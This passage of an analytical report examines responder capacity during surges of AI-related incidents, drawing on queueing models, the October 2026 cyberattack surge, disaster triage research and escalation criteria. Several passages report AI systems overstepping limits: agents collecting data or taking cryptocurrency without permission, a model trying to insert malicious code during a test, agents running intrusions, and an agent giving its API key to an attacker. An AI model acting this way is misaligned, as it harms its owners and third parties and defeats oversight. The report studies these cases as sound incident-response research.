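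Software security flaws are a closer comparison. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their operators, reports that submissions to the main public catalogue of these flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which adds technical details to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. *Who Owns This Agent?* predicts the same problem with agents, because investigators can trace a single agent with existing methods, but each trace requires records and permissions from several organisations.

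Security operations centres, whose analysts check automated alerts for signs of intrusion, plan for overload. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models one such centre as a queue, drawing on discussions with managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the model, about 1,919 alerts arrive each hour, and analysts can check 1,920 in the 80% of their time that they normally spend on alerts. The other 20% is a reserve. When something disrupts normal operations, managers first use the reserve, then help with the alerts themselves, and finally call in extra analysts. The reserve alone raises capacity to about 2,400 alerts an hour, enough to absorb a surge of about 25%. In the example, the surge from the usual 18 incidents a week to 30 is an increase of 67%, which would exceed a reserve of that size.

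The alert model is evidence that queueing theory is useful to people who do this kind of work, but alerts clear much faster than AI incidents. Analysts get through thousands of alerts in an hour, so the backlog from a busy morning may be gone by the afternoon. If each AI incident takes a team a week, the same proportional surge would cause delays lasting weeks or months.

### Refusing incidents

Responders don't have to keep a queue. They can refuse any incident that arrives when every team is busy, as some security firms did in October 2026. Erlang's 1917 formula, now known as Erlang B, gives the share that they refuse:

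B = (a^m / m!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^m/m!)

The 20 teams refuse 11% of incidents when 18 arrive a week and 38% when 30 arrive. At 18 a week, they have enough capacity for 20 but still refuse about two, because those two arrive when every team is busy and the teams can't go back to them when they have free time later. At that rate, the teams are busy only about 80% of the time.

During the four-week surge, the teams would refuse about 46 incidents, close to the 40 that would otherwise be left waiting. But when the surge ended there would be no backlog, and the share refused would soon return to its usual level. Amazon notes that cloud services that reject requests during an outage recover sooner than those that store them, and the same reasoning applies here.

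Whether refusal is better depends on what happens to the refused incidents. Someone whose web request is rejected usually loses a few seconds. An organisation with a misbehaving agent may have nobody else to ask, or it may try five other firms, each of which then has to spend time answering. Under Erlang B, refused cases disappear, so the formula will underestimate the load if they come back. But an organisation that is refused immediately knows that it should shut the agent down itself, while one told to wait may leave it running.

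### How real incidents differ from the model

Real case lengths may be much more uneven than the exponential distribution allows. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that takes account of this for a single team:

W = w × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2

where c is the standard deviation of case length divided by its mean. If all cases are the same length, c is 0 and the wait is half what the simpler formula gives. The exponential distribution has c = 1, which changes nothing. Now suppose nine incidents in ten take half a week and the tenth takes five and a half weeks. The average is still one week, but at 90% utilisation the mean wait rises from nine weeks to nearly 15, because everything behind a long case has to wait for it. Apache's mean resolution time is 10.7 times its median, which suggests extremely uneven lengths, though the records don't separate time spent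 working from time spent waiting. Erlang B does not have this problem, since the share refused depends only on the average length.

An AI tool that reduces the average work per incident can still lengthen waits if it makes incident lengths more uneven. Suppose a tool lets a team finish 90% of incidents in 0.3 weeks each, but misleads the team about the other 10%, which then take six weeks each. Average work per incident falls by 13%. For a team that was 90% utilised, the mean wait falls from nine weeks to 7.6, but for one that was 50% utilised, it rises from one week to 1.6. Bartolucci and Vivo show more generally that an unreliable tool can help overloaded staff but slow down staff who had time to spare.

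In the model, people also work at the same speed however long the queue is. Real people under pressure may work faster by checking less, and Bartolucci and Vivo argue that this is rational, since every hour spent on one case delays all the others. The resulting mistakes later return as new work. Tired people also make worse decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who reviews the actions of AI coding agents, and finds that safety is highest when the agents' guard software refers only some of the actions to the reviewer, because referring all of them wears the reviewer out.

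If delay makes incidents harder to resolve, the teams may never clear the backlog. Suppose an incident that has waited takes 1.2 weeks of work instead of one, perhaps because people have forgotten details. While there is a backlog, the 20 teams finish fewer than 17 incidents a week. If arrivals fall to 10 a week after the surge, the teams still recover, but in six weeks rather than four. If arrivals fall only to 18, the backlog keeps growing, even though the same teams could handle 18 a week indefinitely if they had never fallen behind. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) analyses such queues mathematically and shows that, when delayed customers take long enough to serve, the system tends to stay in one of two states, either with hardly any queue or with a long queue that stops growing only because some customers give up. A temporary surge could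 therefore have a lasting effect even if it caused no further incidents. Unresolved incidents may also cause new ones, which would add to the backlog.

Nobody has published measurements of how delay changes the amount of work an AI incident requires. Delay could add 20%, or 2%, or even reduce the work because some problems go away by themselves. The result depends heavily on this figure when utilisation is high, but hardly at all when it is low.

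Finally, a mean wait says little about harm if the harm depends on a deadline. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes that when an AI agent refers an action to a person, the time allowed for the person's response should depend on how long the action remains reversible. The chance that an incident waits longer than a time t in a shared queue is

D × e^(−(m − a) × t / w)

as *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives for computing tasks. For the 20 teams at 90% utilisation, 41% of incidents wait more than a day and 7% more than a week. At 95%, the figures are 65% and 28%. So if the damage becomes irreversible after a week, that one extra incident per week nearly quadruples the share that responders reach too late.

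When harm grows continuously, the longest waits matter most. If the harm from an incident doubles every week until a team starts work, it will grow on average to 1.3 times its original size at 90% utilisation and 2.7 times at 95%. These averages assume that teams take incidents in order of arrival. Responders would do much better if they could tell which incidents were growing fastest and took those first.

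## October 2026, when cyber responders turned victims away

The closest real case of overwhelmed responders is a surge of cyberattacks in autumn 2026 that security staff call "Black October". A company that finds hackers in its systems usually hires an incident response firm to work out how the hackers got in, remove them and help restore services. By the end of October, some of these firms had so much work that they were turning new victims away.

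### The events in order

Attackers were already using AI before October. The security company Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September, according to its report *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026). In the attack on the retailer, the intruders first typed commands by hand on its web server. They made typing errors, and security software stopped every malicious program they planted. The next day they returned with long, error-free scripts that an AI model had apparently written, and within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving on to other machines. Without AI, the attack might have failed and needed little response.

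On 17 October, a group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA began an 11-day campaign using ARTEX, software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions. A human operator oversaw agents working on several targets at once. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, but that CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at only nine of them.

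On 21 October, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that were about ten years old. Researchers had found them with help from AI models. Word had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. Governments in Europe took websites offline that day. Two days later, Pereira's *Black October* (2026) used that name for the month.

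As of 21 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had seen no attacks using the flaws. By 26 October it had listed them as actively exploited and given civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems, as Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) describes successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but not the mass exploitation that had been feared.

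Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, ran out of capacity on 29 October, the day of the agencies' deadline. Its teams were already overworked when an Asian client reported a breach. Then an American company called about a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company about a breach, and several European companies about hacks. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, told Reuters that the firm turned them all away, and that it refused as many victims that day as it had from January to June. The Reuters article, published in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), gives no number. It describes perhaps only five or six callers, so Sygnia may have refused very few victims in the first half of the year.

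On the same day, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters counts the theft among the events of Black October, but it had little to do with the sudden rise in attacks. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November 2026, the hackers spent months preparing, and their methods included sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's AI tools. A security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) considered the AI tool the only new element.

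### How much the workload rose

Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Many put the increase in October at between 30% and 100%, but they counted different things and compared them with different periods.

| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | calls from regular customers for response teams | not stated | five times as many |
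| Sygnia | cyberattacks | October 2025 | three times as many |
| Wiz | requests to investigate suspected breaches | not stated | three times as many |
| Cisco | incidents | 2026 average | more than double |
| Kroll | incidents | same period of 2025 | up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or similar periods | up about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | incidents | same period of 2025 | up 60% |
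| Rapid7 | incidents | October 2025 | up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | incidents | same period of 2025 | up 27% |
| Sophos | incidents | October 2025 | flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | incidents | October 2025 | flat |

Even Booz Allen's 27% would overload a firm whose staff are normally 90% busy, but none of the firms reported how busy their staff had been beforehand.

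Three firms' results don't fit a general emergency. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, because Rapid7 was seeing an increase only in less serious intrusions. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier. The simplest explanation is that fewer of their customers were attacked. Demand could also have risen without raising their counts if they were too full to take more cases, but Reuters does not describe either firm as full.

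The comparisons with 2025 also cannot show whether the rise was sudden, because steady growth over the year could have produced the same October totals. Growth of about 3% a month would produce Rapid7's 41% rise, and less than 5% a month would produce Kroll's 72%. Beek described Rapid7's increase as part of a climb that had lasted all year.

Counts taken within 2026 are better evidence of a sudden rise. Cisco's volume was more than double its average for the year. Clients of Marsh, an insurance broker, reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Some of this rise may be seasonal. A consultant at GuidePoint told Axios that ransomware gangs, which lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment, had been returning from their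 usual summer lull even before Black October. Most likely, incidents had been increasing for a long time and then increased faster in September and October. This is particularly hard on responders, because the long increase uses up their spare capacity before the surge arrives.

The firms in the survey sell incident response, and saying they are overwhelmed gives customers a reason to reserve their services in advance. Vague statements therefore deserve less weight, such as Palo Alto Networks' report of an industry-wide "acute capacity crunch", for which it gave Reuters no incident figures. But Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress sell similar services and gave figures that made the surge look smaller, so it is unlikely that the whole industry was exaggerating.

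### More attacks, more work for each one, and false alarms

In the survey, the number of incidents and the work per incident did not always rise together. Sophos had the same number of incidents as a year before but billed 23% more hours, so the average incident apparently took about 23% more work. At Rapid7 the number rose, but the added incidents were minor. If a fifth of its incidents had previously been severe, and each of those took ten times as much work as a minor one, a 41% rise made up entirely of minor incidents would increase total work by only about 15%.

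If a firm had both problems, with incidents increasing by 72%, as Kroll's did, and each taking 23% more work, its workload would more than double.

Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, described a much larger change in the work itself. He told Axios that investigations one consultant could once handle now required teams of five to 20 people (Sabin, 2026, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*). A larger team may finish sooner, so each investigation did not necessarily take five to 20 times as much work. Palo Alto would also have needed several times as many people to staff every case this way, so Bettencourt was probably describing the harder cases, in which an intruder has spread through many systems and the customer cannot wait. The Sophos figure is a better guide to the average, though it comes from a single firm.

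Larger teams still reduce the number of victims a firm can help at once. A firm with 100 consultants could run up to 100 investigations if each needs one person, but only ten if each needs ten. Bettencourt's firm was moving employees from other projects into incident response, and its usual subcontractors were fully booked too. Subcontractors are a form of surge capacity, meaning extra capacity that a firm can bring in for a limited time. They help when one firm is busy, but much less when the same events make all its competitors busy in the same week.

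Some of the work did not involve actual attacks. After the PHP disclosure, customers inundated the security company Armadin with messages asking whether they were exposed. Samantha Lewis, its head of threat intelligence, told Axios that her team spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Many did not work. Even Ivanti, a software company with little exposure to the flaws, had a busy week, and its security chief lost sleep.

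False alarms probably account for some of the largest figures in the survey. GuidePoint counted calls and Wiz counted requests about suspected breaches. Both figures would rise if worried customers asked for checks that found nothing, or if victims refused by one firm called several others. Counts of cases a firm worked on, such as Kroll's, measure attacks more reliably, but they leave out everyone the firm refused.

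The PHP flaws were a common cause, so responders could share some of the resulting work. Once Lewis's team had shown that an exploit did not work, no other customer needed the same test. Responders can reuse much less from a ransomware investigation, because they have to find out what the intruders did in each victim's systems.

### Exhausted responders

Responders met part of the extra demand by working harder. If the same Sophos employees did all of the additional 23%, a 40-hour week grew to about 49 hours. "The last month has been the longest year of my life," said Justin Timothy, the GuidePoint consultant who had described the end of the summer lull. An executive at Veeam told Reuters about deep sighs and unshaven faces on video calls. The chief cybersecurity strategist at NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, said colleagues had complained of exhaustion.

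Bettencourt compared the surge with the one that followed the SolarWinds attack, a 2020 espionage campaign in which Russian hackers reached many organisations through one company's software. He said that earlier surges had ended, but this year's workload kept increasing. Staff can work long hours for a few weeks if they know that a rest is coming. Some of the defenders Sabin describes expect the pressure to last 12 to 18 months. Overtime may start to reduce capacity long before then, as tired people make mistakes or resign. Bettencourt's staff also worried that the AI tools meant to reduce their workload might later replace them.

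None of these firms has published figures on resignations, sick leave or error rates for the period. The accounts of exhaustion are believable and come from several countries, but they cannot show how much capacity was lost.

### What became of the victims

Only one of the victims that Sygnia refused has a known outcome. That victim, an American company, decided to pay the ransomware gang, but when it tried, the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." They promised to return when they had capacity. Reuters does not report whether the company would have refused to pay if Sygnia had been available, or whether it got its systems back.

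The reply also suggests that the attacks were only partly automated. AI agents may have let the gang break into more companies than before, but it apparently still needed people to negotiate with victims and collect the money. The attackers had their own queue, which delayed their victim further.

Nobody seems to have followed up the other refused victims. Some may have found help quickly, since Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier, and a victim refused by several firms could still be accepted by another. But the victim would have to find a firm with room while the intruders were doing damage. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes Greg Davison, who spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks. The response firms he called for help were at capacity.

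Contracts partly decided who got help. Some companies pay a response firm a retainer, a fee to have it on call. Marsh warned in November that these clients may come first, EconoTimes reports. Companies without a retainer may get help only if the firm can spare the staff. A firm's place on an insurer's approved list does not guarantee that it will have staff available. So a company with a retainer and a minor intrusion might get help before a hospital with a severe one and no retainer.

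There is therefore good evidence that some responders were at full capacity, but almost none about how much harm their refusals did. Measuring that harm would require comparing how long intruders stayed and how much the attacks cost for victims who were refused and for similar victims who got help.

### What happened in November

Comparable incident counts for November do not seem to exist yet, but responders did not describe any relief. On 9 November, NBC News reported that executives at CrowdStrike, Kroll and Google's Mandiant said some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away, though it did not say how many. Mandiant's chief technology officer said demand had accelerated over the previous two months. On 12 November, Marsh said incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders. In early December, researchers at Palo Alto Networks warned that security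 teams would need structural changes to handle the workload, according to *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026).

Serious new attacks continued. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, according to an anonymous source in Scripps News' *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026). Kobie (2026) notes in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that the British prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These cases cover only prominent victims, so they don't show whether serious attacks were more common than in October.

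Some failures that looked like part of the surge were probably unrelated to it. Outages at Microsoft Outlook and several banks alarmed Americans in November, and officials told a House committee that they had "no indication" of coordinated cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *“No indication” recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026). Ordinary breakdowns during a surge of attacks still take up investigators' time, because someone has to check whether they are attacks.

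### How much of the rise was due to AI

Many security experts blame AI for the surge. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers as having become "babysitters" for AI agents that attack websites on their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit software flaws. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, said AI could account for "a significant number" of incidents among the firm's clients.

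It is much harder to show how large that number is. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. It lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI did part of the attack, rather than only assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The change in what attackers use AI for is clearer than the change in the total, because the total also grows when security companies become more eager to write about AI.

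These 177 attacks are few compared with the 105 incidents that Marsh's clients alone reported in two weeks. The comparison understates AI's role, because each entry on the website is an operation that may have many victims, and most attacks never appear in a public report. Still, no published count shows that AI caused most of the extra work in October. EconoTimes makes the same point, citing Google's finding that most successful intrusions resulted from human mistakes and organisational weaknesses. That finding comes from 2025 investigations, so it is weak evidence about autumn 2026, when attackers had better tools.

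The two explanations are also compatible. Marsh describes attackers using AI to find unpatched software, exposed systems and weak login controls much faster than before. The weaknesses were human mistakes, but AI may be why so many of them led to incidents in the same few weeks. In September, experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) had argued that established security measures could largely control the danger. The October incidents don't refute them, since many of the victims had apparently not taken those measures. But an organisation that has neglected maintenance for years can't catch up in the week that attackers find its weaknesses.

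### How far the case carries over to misbehaving AI

Nearly all of this work came from people who used AI to attack, or from fear that they would. AI systems acting without permission caused very little of it. Lake describes three such cases that came to light around that time. One of Anthropic's Claude models collected vote counts from a public website in Georgia without being asked, an OpenAI agent took nearly worthless test cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet, and another Claude model tried to insert malicious code into a software project during a British government test in July. The October surge is therefore evidence about how responders cope with many incidents, but not about how often AI systems will misbehave.

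Misbehaving AI agents could be easier to deal with than hackers because a company can usually switch off its own agent, while a criminal who wants its money will look for another way in. If most AI incidents ended when the owner switched off the agent, they would take far less work than the intrusions that kept Sygnia's teams at capacity. This advantage disappears if nobody knows who runs the agent, or if the agent has already damaged other people's systems.

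In another respect, many simultaneous AI failures could be harder to handle than the October surge. Hacking victims could choose among many response firms, and some had no more cases than usual. If an AI incident requires someone to examine the underlying model, only one developer's engineers may be able to do it, and victims would have nowhere else to go if that developer kept them waiting.

Sabin (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that AI agents could overwhelm the internet's defences just by using familiar hacking methods faster. Their victims would then compete with the victims of criminal hackers for the same investigators. A company whose servers were under attack from somebody's runaway coding agent on 29 October would have been calling Sygnia at the same time as the ransomware victims.

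## Noticing incidents and deciding which come first

A firm with more callers than teams, as Sygnia had in October, has to choose whom to help. Doctors face the same choice after a bombing or a train crash. They have developed rules for choosing, and researchers have measured how well those rules work.

### How triage works after a disaster

START (simple triage and rapid treatment) is one of the most widely used sets of rules. It dates from the 1980s and is meant to find people who could die within an hour without treatment. A responder should need less than a minute per casualty, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Duarte Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022). The responder makes four checks in order.

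1. Walking. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag, for minor injuries, and moves to a separate area.
2. Breathing. If a casualty isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag, which means dead or beyond help. Someone who starts breathing again, or who is breathing much too fast, gets a red tag and needs treatment immediately.
3. Circulation. The responder presses a fingernail and watches how quickly the colour returns, or feels for a pulse. Poor circulation means a red tag.
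4. Mental state. The responder gives a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Anyone who can't follow it gets a red tag. Anyone who can gets a yellow tag, for serious injuries that can wait.

Triage reorders the queue but doesn't shorten it. *Simulated Mass Casualty Incident Triage Exercise for Training Medical Personnel* (Brinley Rajagopal, Jasperse and Boysen Osborn, 2020) presents a training game in which staff can tag patients much faster than treatment teams can see them, so a backlog forms in each treatment area almost at once.

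Hospitals normally try to do the most they can for each patient, but in a disaster they aim to save the most lives. Frykberg (2002) explains in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* that some patients given a black tag are alive and might survive with intensive care, but the same staff could save several others in the time it would take. Whether an injury counts as beyond help therefore depends on the number of casualties and the hospital's resources. A patient with a severe head injury who would have surgery on an ordinary night might be given a black tag after a bombing.

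### Overtriage and deaths

Triage staff can mistakenly rank a serious case as minor (undertriage) or a minor case as serious (overtriage). Trauma centres usually worry more about undertriage, because it can kill the patient, whereas overtriage mostly wastes time and money. Frykberg says that, to avoid missing any serious cases, they accept that about half of the patients they rank as serious will turn out not to be.

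Frykberg argued that overtriage can also kill when a hospital is overwhelmed, because staff who are busy with minor injuries find the critical ones too late. He gathered figures from ten bombings, or groups of bombings, between 1969 and 1995, with 1,880 survivors, including 294 with critical injuries. For each, he compared overtriage, the share of people sent for immediate care who didn't need it, with the share of critically injured survivors who died. Overtriage ranged from 8% to 80%, and deaths among the critically injured from 0% to 37%. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.92 out of a possible 1. After the 1974 pub bombings in Guildford, England, overtriage was 8% and none of the 22 critically injured survivors died. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, it was 80% and seven of 19 died.

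Some of these rates rest on very few patients. One of three critically injured survivors died at Cu Chi in Vietnam, and one of four after the Old Bailey bombing in London. Cu Chi and Beirut were also remote, so responders had to evacuate nearly everyone over long distances, which both raised overtriage and delayed treatment. But the correlation in Frykberg's figures is still 0.89 without Cu Chi, Beirut and the Old Bailey. A more serious problem is that a chaotic disaster could cause both bad sorting and more deaths, even if neither caused the other.

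A computer model can vary overtriage while keeping everything else the same. Hirshberg, Scott and colleagues (2005), in *How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?*, modelled the disaster plan of a large American trauma centre and ran simulated casualties through it, based on 223 patients from 22 bombings treated at an Israeli hospital. They scored each critical patient's care by which staff and facilities were available. As casualties arrived faster, the quality of care barely changed at first, then fell steeply, and finally levelled off at a low standard.

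The hospital could keep up good care for 4.6 critical patients an hour with the staff and rooms immediately available, and for 7.1 once its disaster plan was fully in operation. Overtriage of 50% cut the 4.6 to 3.8, and overtriage of 75% cut it to 2.7. If the model defines overtriage as Frykberg does, 50% means that one minor casualty comes in for every critical one. In that case 3.8 minor casualties displace 0.8 critical patients, so each uses about a fifth as much capacity as a critical patient. At 75% the same calculation gives nearly a quarter. A few such mistakes matter little, but there can be a great many after a bombing because most survivors have minor injuries.

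Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, disputed the link between overtriage and deaths. In their simulation, deaths could rise or fall when overtriage rose, depending on why it rose. When more people with minor injuries arrived, they competed with critical patients for treatment, and more of the critical patients died. When fewer critical patients arrived, overtriage also rose, because minor cases made up a larger share of those sent for immediate care, but deaths fell. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected deaths more than overtriage did.

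Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, including Frykberg and Hirshberg, replied in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says “Yes”* (2008). They objected that casualties in the simulation arrive in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens, and that it ties treatment bays to operating theatres although few critical patients need surgery. But when they added four more recent events to Frykberg's graph, they found that hospitals in recent urban disasters had coped better with overtriage, for reasons they couldn't identify. After the London bombings of July 2005, for example, one hospital received seriously injured patients at a peak rate of 18 an hour, far above the 4.6 or 7.1 in the 2005 model, yet only three of the city's 20 critically injured survivors died. The peak was brief, with 27 seriously injured patients arriving in all, so it doesn't refute the model,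 but one American hospital's plan is clearly a poor guide to what other hospitals can manage.

Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides expect overtriage to do the most harm when minor cases push the workload past what staff can handle, and little harm when staff have time to spare. A team responding to AI incidents could therefore investigate many false alarms if it is normally busy 50% of the time, but the same number would overload it if it is normally busy 95% of the time.

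### How accurately people sort

START is simple, but people often misclassify patients when using it. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) reports a meta-analysis in which START's overall accuracy was 73%, with 14% of patients overtriaged and 10% undertriaged. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%.

Results from two real disasters show opposite triage errors. After a train crash in California, responders sorted only 66 of 148 casualties correctly. They gave 79 too high a priority, which created a lot of unnecessary work, and gave three too low a priority. Duarte Wisnesky and colleagues report that when researchers applied three triage systems to records of 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings, each system gave its highest priority to only half of the critically injured, and to nobody else.

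People make mistakes even when they have all the information. Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, studied 1,090 simulated casualties in full-scale exercises held over ten years. Actors wore cards listing every sign that the START triage rules require, so anyone who followed the rules should have been right nearly every time. Responders triaged 83.6% of casualties correctly, overtriaged 12.6% and undertriaged 3.7%. One likely reason for the errors is that clinicians also used their own judgement. For instance, a fast heart rate made overtriage more likely, although START does not use heart rate. The study measured accuracy as agreement with START, so some of these errors may have been sensible decisions.

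Two findings are encouraging for anyone who has to recruit extra responders quickly. In an Italian trial with 400 non-medical first responders, those given last-minute training in the START triage method sorted 94% of paper cases correctly, compared with 60% for those without it. A second round of triage can also make up for imperfect sorting. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* (2010) describes a computer model of an emergency department with five trauma teams, in which two rounds of triage at 80% accuracy delayed saturation of the teams about as long as a single perfect round.

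A second round of triage that checks only the cases the first round passed will filter out more minor cases, but it will also miss more urgent ones. If each round wrongly passes 20% of the minor cases, only 4% get through both. But if each round also misses 20% of the urgent cases, just 64% of those get through. The second round therefore needs to check some rejected cases too. It also has to make different mistakes from the first. Language models often give the same wrong answers, so a second model checking the first may add less than a second doctor would.

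### Testing criteria for AI incidents

People who respond to AI incidents have no triage method as simple or as well tested as START. In the best test so far, Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents.

The criteria are questions asked in order. Did AI help cause the incident, and do existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses? Is it one of the three events that always require escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of its model? Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that responders should assess them together? What harm has it done, and how severe was it? Does containing it require several countries, and has it done irreversible damage across borders? Finally, was it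 a near miss that reveals a danger elsewhere?

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | escalate | on the list for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | escalate | severe when assessed together |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | escalate | severe when assessed together |
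| Russian influence campaigns used generative AI | escalate | shared pattern, cross-border and irreversible |
| A network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | escalate | shared pattern, cross-border and irreversible |
| A platform for AI agents exposed its database | alert | near miss |
| A coding agent attacked a software maintainer | alert | relevant elsewhere but not severe enough |
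| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military systems chose targets | discard | excluded by existing rules |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't report a user who later carried out a school shooting | discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part, such as the espionage. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour, and OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single image or conversation would have qualified for escalation, and grouping them only partly solved the problem. When Gomez and colleagues used severity scales with numerical thresholds, neither the group of images nor the group of conversations reached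 the required level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scales did not combine scores across categories.

The school shooting case shows another gap in the criteria, which cover incidents that AI caused but not ones it might have helped to prevent. OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, and according to the allegation, somebody had the warning and didn't pass it on.

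Existing laws would miss more incidents. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage, when it may be too late to do much about it. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for similar automatic reporting when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer can see that its model has given someone instructions for a weapon, but not what that person does next.

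The test covered only ten incidents, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The team had also designed the criteria it was testing. More importantly for overloaded responders, all ten incidents were already known to be worth studying. The test therefore provides little evidence about overtriage, which depends on how the criteria would handle thousands of ordinary reports. The criteria also don't rank the five escalated incidents.

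Gomez and colleagues propose that AI responders escalate when a type of harm becomes unusually frequent, instead of raising a permanent alarm about something that happens every day. Banks treat fraud this way, expecting some all the time and escalating only when their losses exceed a set tolerance. This could directly help with saturation. The same method could be used on the total workload to detect an overload of independent failures, which grouping by cause would miss. But it requires a reliable record of what is normal, and a few developers hold most of the data.

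### When nobody can process everything

The US National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software flaws run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has already had to start sorting in this way. Its backlog kept growing in 2025 even though the institute did a record amount of work that year. *Who Owns This Agent?* reports that the backlog forced the institute to adopt risk-based triage, giving priority to the flaws most likely to matter instead of trying to process them all.

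This was probably the right decision, but it shifts some of the work to the companies that use the software. They use the details that the institute adds, such as severity scores, to decide what to fix first. Without those details, each company has to judge the risk itself or leave it unjudged. An AI safety agency that stopped investigating minor reports could similarly shift work to hospitals and small firms, which are much less able to assess a strange agent.

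Software flaws are also easier to rank than AI incidents in one respect. The catalogue describes a flaw the same way for everyone, and the flaw itself stays the same until someone deals with it, although attackers may start using it. An AI agent that is still running can change what it does before anyone responds.

### How false alarms hide real incidents

Responders have to pick out real incidents from false alarms before they can rank them. Suppose a company's monitor checks 100,000 agent sessions a week, and 20 of them contain serious misbehaviour. The monitor catches 95% of the serious cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will raise about 1,019 alarms a week, of which 19 are real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs more than six full-time staff, and they will see about 53 false alarms for every real one. Staff who have just dismissed 50 alarms will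 probably look less carefully at the next. Security teams faced the same problem with the false PHP exploits in October 2026.

METR, whose work includes detecting misbehaviour by AI agents, missed a large theft from its own account. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran agents through an app that AI had largely written. A bug silently turned off the login check and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a company's models on the owner's account. METR (2026) says the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks.

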